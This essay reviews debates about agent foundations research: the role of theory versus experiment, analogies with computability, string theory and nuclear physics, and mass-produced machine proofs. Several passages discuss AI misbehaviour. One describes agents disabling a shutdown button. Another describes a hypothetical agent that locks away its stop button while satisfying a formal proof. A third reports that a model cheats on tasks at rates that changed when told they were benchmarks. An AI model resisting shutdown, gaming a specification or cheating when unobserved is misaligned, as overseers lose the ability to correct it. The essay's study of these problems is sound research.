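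A longer list of successes wouldn't help much. Suppose people wrote 100 theories for domains with checkable answers and 10 for domains without, and a fifth of each kind succeeded. Then 20 of the 22 successes would come from domains with checkable answers, even though checkable answers made no difference to the success rate. To find out whether they do make a difference, we would have to count the failures too, and most of those are forgotten.

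Theorists find their mistakes by testing their ideas on cases, and this supports the premise better than the list of successes does. Turing could test his definition on π as soon as he had written it down. Broggi's examples were all countably additive, so none of them could show him his error. A theorist with no cases at all is worse off than Broggi, and would be even if the list of successes were much shorter.

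In the comments on Altair's 2025 essay, an anonymous critic argued that attempts at difficult science without experimental feedback "almost universally fail". A commenter called aysja replied with a list of concepts that came from thinking rather than experiments, including Einstein's analysis of simultaneity, Turing machines and Landauer's limit.

Landauer's limit is a good test of the reply. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer calculated that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT log 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and physicists couldn't measure heat on that scale until 2012. But Landauer derived the limit from thermodynamics, which engineers had been testing on engines for more than a century. Einstein likewise started from a well-tested theory of electricity and magnetism. These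 examples show that theorists can get far ahead of experiments if they start from something that experiments have already confirmed.

Aysja also pointed out that most experiments are forgotten, as most theories are, and that a success rate doesn't measure how much each success is worth. An approach that works once in 100 attempts and yields 1,000 units of value when it does averages 10 units per attempt, twice as much as one that works half the time and yields 10. The critic answered that forgotten experiments are a sign of health, because scientists use experiments to find out which ideas to drop. The critic's point seems stronger to me. A low success rate is tolerable when people can see the failures, but people can keep proving correct theorems from a wrong definition of an agent for years.

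The history of Fréchet's abstract integral supports both sides of the argument. The integral lacked good examples for years and then became essential to Kolmogorov's system, so a critic who had dismissed it for lack of applications would have been wrong. But Fréchet had generalised an integral that mathematicians used every day. Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism extend ordinary probability in a similar way, whereas a general definition of an agent has no equally trusted predecessor.

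### Is agency like computation?

Altair compares agent foundations with computability theory, where people with the right definition of computation could make progress without checking it against physical machines. The critic replies that computation may be an exception, because many intuitive ideas have no neat formal theory. In making the comparison, Altair assumes that agency has such a theory, which is what Altair has to show.

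To support this, the critic quoted an old exchange about planets. A user named Villiam had imagined one group of astronomers who insist that planets move in circles, and another who say that no simple rule will ever fit. The circle group is wrong, but its successors find the true orbits. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had replied that this approach works for planets but would go badly for people who study happiness or start-ups, where elegant equations rest on unjustified simplifications. Ngo has since joined the discussion to say that his position has changed dramatically, and he now thinks researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. The critic can no longer count on Ngo's support, but Ngo's older argument still has to be answered.

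Mateusz Bagiński, another commenter, had doubted that researchers could understand agents without experiments. Altair's comparison with computing persuaded him that work on whiteboards and paper might be enough, but he thinks agency may equally well resemble complex systems, where people can prove some things and have to observe or simulate the rest. His example is Kleiber's law, which biologists found by measurement. An animal's energy use grows roughly as the ¾ power of its mass, so an animal 10,000 times heavier uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Geoffrey West and colleagues later derived the law from the geometry of the body's supply networks. They would be unlikely to have looked for the derivation without the measurements.

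A commenter called Kaarel doubts that there will be a single theory of agents. He expects many branches of different kinds, as in philosophy or engineering, and counts Pascal's work on probability and Turing's on computation among those that already exist. If he is right, whether to wait for practice is a separate question for each branch. For example, mathematicians can check today that FairBot cooperates, however "agent" ends up being defined.

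### Do agent theorists have anything to check?

Altair wrote that he finds it "hard to even think of how experiments would be relevant" to what he does. He reads mathematics, paces around and tries to prove theorems. He gave several reasons. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and he thinks they would be fatally dangerous by default, so building one to learn from it would not be worth the risk. Existing AI models don't show the phenomenon he wants to understand. He also thinks he lacks understanding rather than data. Chemists needed many observations because everyday experience fits too many theories of matter. For agents, he thinks decades of living among people and long discussions with other researchers are enough.

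Altair doesn't claim that anyone could do this from nothing. He thinks Archimedes could not have worked out computability theory, because nothing in his life would have suggested the idea of a computing machine, but that people in Charles Babbage's time could have. Altair also welcomes experiments in other parts of AI safety, where researchers ask how existing models work or how they are dangerous.

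The anonymous critic replied that Altair has plenty to experiment on, since humans are generally intelligent and act like agents some of the time, and AI models are cheap to run and easy to question. The critic asked why anyone should expect a theory of agency that explains nothing about either to describe the first powerful AI systems. The critic also quoted Nate Soares, who co-wrote MIRI's agenda and expects those systems to be a mess of interconnected improvisations with no clearly separate goal.

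The critic's example was the coherence argument. Suppose an agent will pay a cent to swap an orange for an apple, another cent to swap the apple for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for the orange. After three swaps it has its orange back and is three cents poorer. Coherence theorems show that an agent that avoids all such losses, and meets some further conditions, must act as if it were maximising expected utility. The theorems are sound, but a real system may never be offered this cycle of trades, or may refuse the third swap without having consistent preferences about anything else. Researchers have to examine a particular model to learn how closely it resembles a utility maximiser.

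Altair replied that by "experiments" he had not meant all contact with reality. He wrote that he constantly worried about whether his assumptions matched the world, and that once he had a theory that made strong claims, he would work out concrete ways to apply it. He did not yet have one after a little over three years of work on the problem, and would not be surprised to need a few more years.

That is a fair description of early theoretical work, and it answers the charge that he doesn't care whether the theory applies. But mistakes could still go undetected, because until the theory is finished only the researchers' own judgement can correct it. The critic's reply also weakens the argument from history. If humans and current models are usable cases, then agent theorists already have cases to study, and the complaint is that some of them don't use them.

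*Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* makes a milder criticism. It accepts the case for theoretical work but argues that the field sometimes leaves its assumptions implicit and reasons backwards from abstractions, and it asks for explicit axioms. Explicit axioms would help readers see which assumption to attack, but Broggi's axioms were explicit and he still drew a false conclusion from them.

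### The comparison with string theory

Nate Showell, another commenter on Altair's essay, thinks that agent foundations has the fault that the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder finds in string theory: its practitioners choose a subject that nobody can test. String theorists describe elementary particles as tiny vibrating strings, mostly at energies far beyond any experiment, and study the smallest distances and the earliest moments of the universe. Agent theorists study idealised superintelligent systems. In Showell's view, both groups use the things they can observe mainly as targets to fit their models to, and neither makes testable predictions about them.

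Altair called this a misconception. He wants a general theory of agency that can make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Showell replied that he had meant idealised superintelligence as the method, not the goal, and asked to see a prediction. Altair denied that it was the usual method either. As far as he knew, it didn't describe most of the work of Scott Garrabrant, who led the research on logical induction, or of several other researchers he named.

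Cole Wyeth predicted that language models, without any special training, would be reasonably good at guessing how sequences drawn from Solomonoff's probability distribution continue, and later reported that they apparently are. In this distribution, a program n binary digits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and the probability of a sequence is the total weight of the programs that produce it. A million zeros in a row have a very short program, so they are far more probable than a million random digits. Wyeth added that Peter Bloem had found that training a model on a similar task first made it better at predicting ordinary text.

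Wyeth himself called the link very loose. "Reasonably good" is a vague standard, and a model could meet it for reasons unrelated to Solomonoff's theory. The result also concerns prediction, whereas most worries about alignment concern what a system tries to achieve. Still, Wyeth used a theory of ideal reasoning to make a prediction about existing models, which is what Showell had asked for.

Agent foundations is worse off than string theory in one respect, because nobody has measured values that a theory of agency must reproduce. Mitchell Porter pointed out in the same discussion that the real test of a version of string theory is whether it gives the observed masses and interaction strengths of the known particles. These are hard to calculate from the theory, but physicists know the right values to many decimal places.

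### Reasons for starting early

Soares and Fallenstein claimed that certain theoretical insights have to come before application where mistakes can kill people. They didn't claim that theory usually comes first, and wrote that theory and application have each often preceded the other. Historical examples can't refute a claim about what ought to happen, although they can suggest that developing the theory first will be difficult.

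They wanted problems that people could make progress on at once, that few others were studying, that mattered for safe systems in particular, and that nobody could safely hand over to an AI. They also thought researchers should understand both exactly what problem a system is meant to solve and why a given practical system solves it. The second has to wait until the system exists, but they thought work on the first could start in 2014.

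Their model was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because no move follows by necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly in principle, by working backwards through a tree of possible moves. Suppose we can make either of two moves. After the first, the opponent can choose between positions worth 3 and 5 to us, and after the second between positions worth 2 and 9. The opponent will choose the lower value each time, so the first move guarantees 3 and the second only 2. A complete tree for chess is far too large to build, but it defines what a practical shortcut should approximate.

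Shannon's work on chess is a good example, but it supports less than Soares and Fallenstein want. Although he wrote before computers could play a decent game, people had played chess for centuries under exact rules, and every finished game has a result. So his theory, too, had existing cases to build on.

They also doubted that testing would ever be enough. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported that an automated search for an oscillating circuit had instead produced a simple radio, which picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers through the tracks on the circuit board. A simulation that included only the parts that seemed relevant would never have shown this solution. A system smarter than its designers might find many such solutions, and some could be catastrophic.

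### Failures that nobody can undo

Bernoulli could recommend more observations because a wrong estimate of a probability does little harm and another trial is always possible. If an early failure of a powerful AI system can't be undone, developers can't try again. On this view, the mature practice that some people want to wait for can't develop in the usual way.

A long run of successes would offer little reassurance. If each new generation of systems had a 2 per cent chance of failing irreversibly, the probability of at least one such failure in 30 generations would be 45 per cent. Yet developers would most likely see a series of successes first and might take it as proof that their methods work. Testing could in principle measure the risk, but developers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that its probability is below 1 in 1,000. The trials would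 also have to resemble real use, which is hard to arrange if the failure can happen only when the system has real power.

The possibility of irreversible failure is a strong argument against relying on trial and error alone. It is a weaker argument for agent foundations, because needing a theory doesn't make a correct one any more likely. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that early work might be irrelevant but considered it riskier to make no preparations. But the possibility of irreversible failure supports delaying the dangerous systems at least as well as it supports early work on theory.

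Altair finds encouragement in nuclear physics, where physicists got the first reactions and detonations mostly right on the first try. Before Enrico Fermi's group started the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, it had built a series of smaller piles of uranium and graphite that could not sustain one. A pile too small to run on its own still multiplies the neutrons from a source placed inside it, and the multiplication grows without limit as the pile approaches the critical size. Suppose a pile multiplies the neutrons 5 times at 40 layers and 10 times at 48. The reciprocals are 0.2 and 0.1, and if they keep falling in a straight line, they reach 0 at 56 layers. The physicists therefore know the critical size, where the danger begins, before they build a pile that large.

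So they reasoned from measurements as well as first principles. They could safely measure a quantity in small piles, and they had a theory of how it would change in bigger ones. The word "mostly" also matters, because in 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected 6. Its designers had assumed that one form of lithium in it would hardly react.

### Testing theories on today's agents

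The nuclear example suggests a middle course in which theorists write definitions now and test them on existing agents. The shutdown problem, one of the small puzzles in Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, shows how this might work. The task is to design an agent's preferences so that it shuts down when someone presses a button and doesn't try to prevent or cause the press.

Suppose the agent values finishing its task at 10 and being shut down at 0. If it expects someone to press its shutdown button, it gains 10 by disabling the button. If the designers raise the value of a shutdown to 12, the agent gains 2 by pressing the button itself. If they make the two values equal, it gains nothing by disabling the button or pressing it. Soares and Fallenstein regard this last idea, which comes from Stuart Armstrong, as only a partial solution. One difficulty is that an agent that gains nothing from a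 working button has no reason to avoid breaking it by accident.

Everyone agrees on what the agent should do here, so the answer can be checked. Developers can also give a real agent a long task and a working stop button, and count how often it interferes with the button. A theorist could write down in advance what a proposed definition implies for twenty new situations, then compare those predictions with the results. The theorist should also test a simple rival, such as "the agent will do what it did in the most similar earlier case". If the theory predicts no better than the rival, the theorist has found a weakness that no proof would have shown.

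Some experiments don't need an AI model. *Empirical vs mathematical joints of nature*, by Alex Altair and Elizabeth, compares agent foundations with chaos theory, another field that they consider closer to mathematics than to science. One early discovery in chaos theory came from a computer. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a weather simulation from numbers rounded to three decimal places, and the new weather soon looked nothing like the old. The result surprised him even though he was observing equations rather than the atmosphere. A commenter on Altair's essay hopes for something similar from cellular automata, simple grids of cells that change by fixed rules, but admits to never having managed to explain why.

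Lessons from weak agents may not apply to strong ones. Telling Claude Fable 5.1 that a task was part of a benchmark barely changed how often it cheated, but telling Fable 5.2 made a large difference. A theorist who generalized from Fable 5.1 would have been wrong about the next version. Neutron multiplication was useful to physicists because they knew how it changed as a nuclear pile grew. Nobody knows of a quantity in today's agents that changes as predictably and would warn of a dangerous agent.

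Some theoretical results do carry over to future systems. Turing's proof that no program can predict the behaviour of every other program holds for all programs, however capable. Results of this kind hold as long as their assumptions do, so the experiments should test those assumptions. Failures to carry over are also useful, because if a definition works for one version of a model but not the next, theorists learn where it depends on capability while the mistake is still easy to correct.

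### When proofs become cheap

The anonymous critic warned that mathematics can give researchers a false sense of certainty. That kind of certainty became much easier to obtain in 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was releasing a broad range of new results from an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372 problems, of which OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63 per cent and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. They estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. OpenAI had put the cost of ten earlier results, announced in August, at about $200 each, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

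*‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (The New York Times, 2026) reported that mathematicians were divided between excitement and alarm, and that some of the papers had been corrected or withdrawn. The success rate was lower than the number of results suggests, because the model had tried about 4,000 problems and had an answer of some kind for roughly 9 per cent of them.

For 42 per cent of the problems, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This rules out errors of logic, but a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Nobody had confirmed this for the new results when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release. The difficulty had already come up with OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing liquids. Hindustan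 Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution, but a different one from the paper's.

The Navier–Stokes problem had been stated precisely years earlier, but agent theorists often have no agreed statement to translate into Lean. Suppose a company wants proof that its agent accepts being shut down, and asks for a theorem that the agent stops whenever someone presses the button. An agent that locks the door to the room with the button satisfies this theorem, since nobody ever presses it. Lean would accept the proof, and the company would have certified an agent that prevents its own shutdown.

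Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that it would be risky to delegate a crucial task before understanding exactly what the task is. They thought an AI system might find increasingly good approximations to Bayesian reasoning, because people already know what that is. It would be much harder to ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are" without a theory of probability.

Cheap proofs could still improve definitions indirectly. A theorist with 40 candidate definitions and five desired theorems for each has 200 statements to prove or refute. At the costs Leech and colleagues estimate, attempting them all would take between $20,000 and $200,000, less than many research grants, though many of the attempts would fail. Of the 372 results, 78 were counterexamples, which are often what a theorist with a bad definition needs. A model could have found Broggi's mistake within minutes. But it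 could not have established that the human computers of 1936 were the right thing for Turing to define, because for that he had to think about what people do with pencil and paper.

### Who still works on agent foundations?

In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. The members of its agent foundations team left later that year. MIRI's reason was a lack of time, not a belief that the theory came too early to be right. The decision also fits the argument from irreversible failure, since an organisation that expects neither theory nor practice to be ready will try to delay the technology.

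Research continued elsewhere. Altair works at Dovetail, a small group that studies the mathematics of agents. In 2026, Kosoy and her colleagues were still publishing on robust bandits, and other researchers tested the first infra-Bayesian learning agent. Levine was trying to interest more mathematicians in problems like FairBot's. Altair told his critics that agent foundations is not yet a cohesive field and that its existing work is hard to understand. He would like the field to have as many researchers as nuclear physics or cosmology once had.

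His aims are more modest than his critics sometimes assume. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, he writes that he wants to use proofs to understand how systems behave, not to build a provably safe AI system. He works on theory partly because he is better at it than at other things. He thinks one more person's effort would be better used slowing AI down than working on agent foundations.
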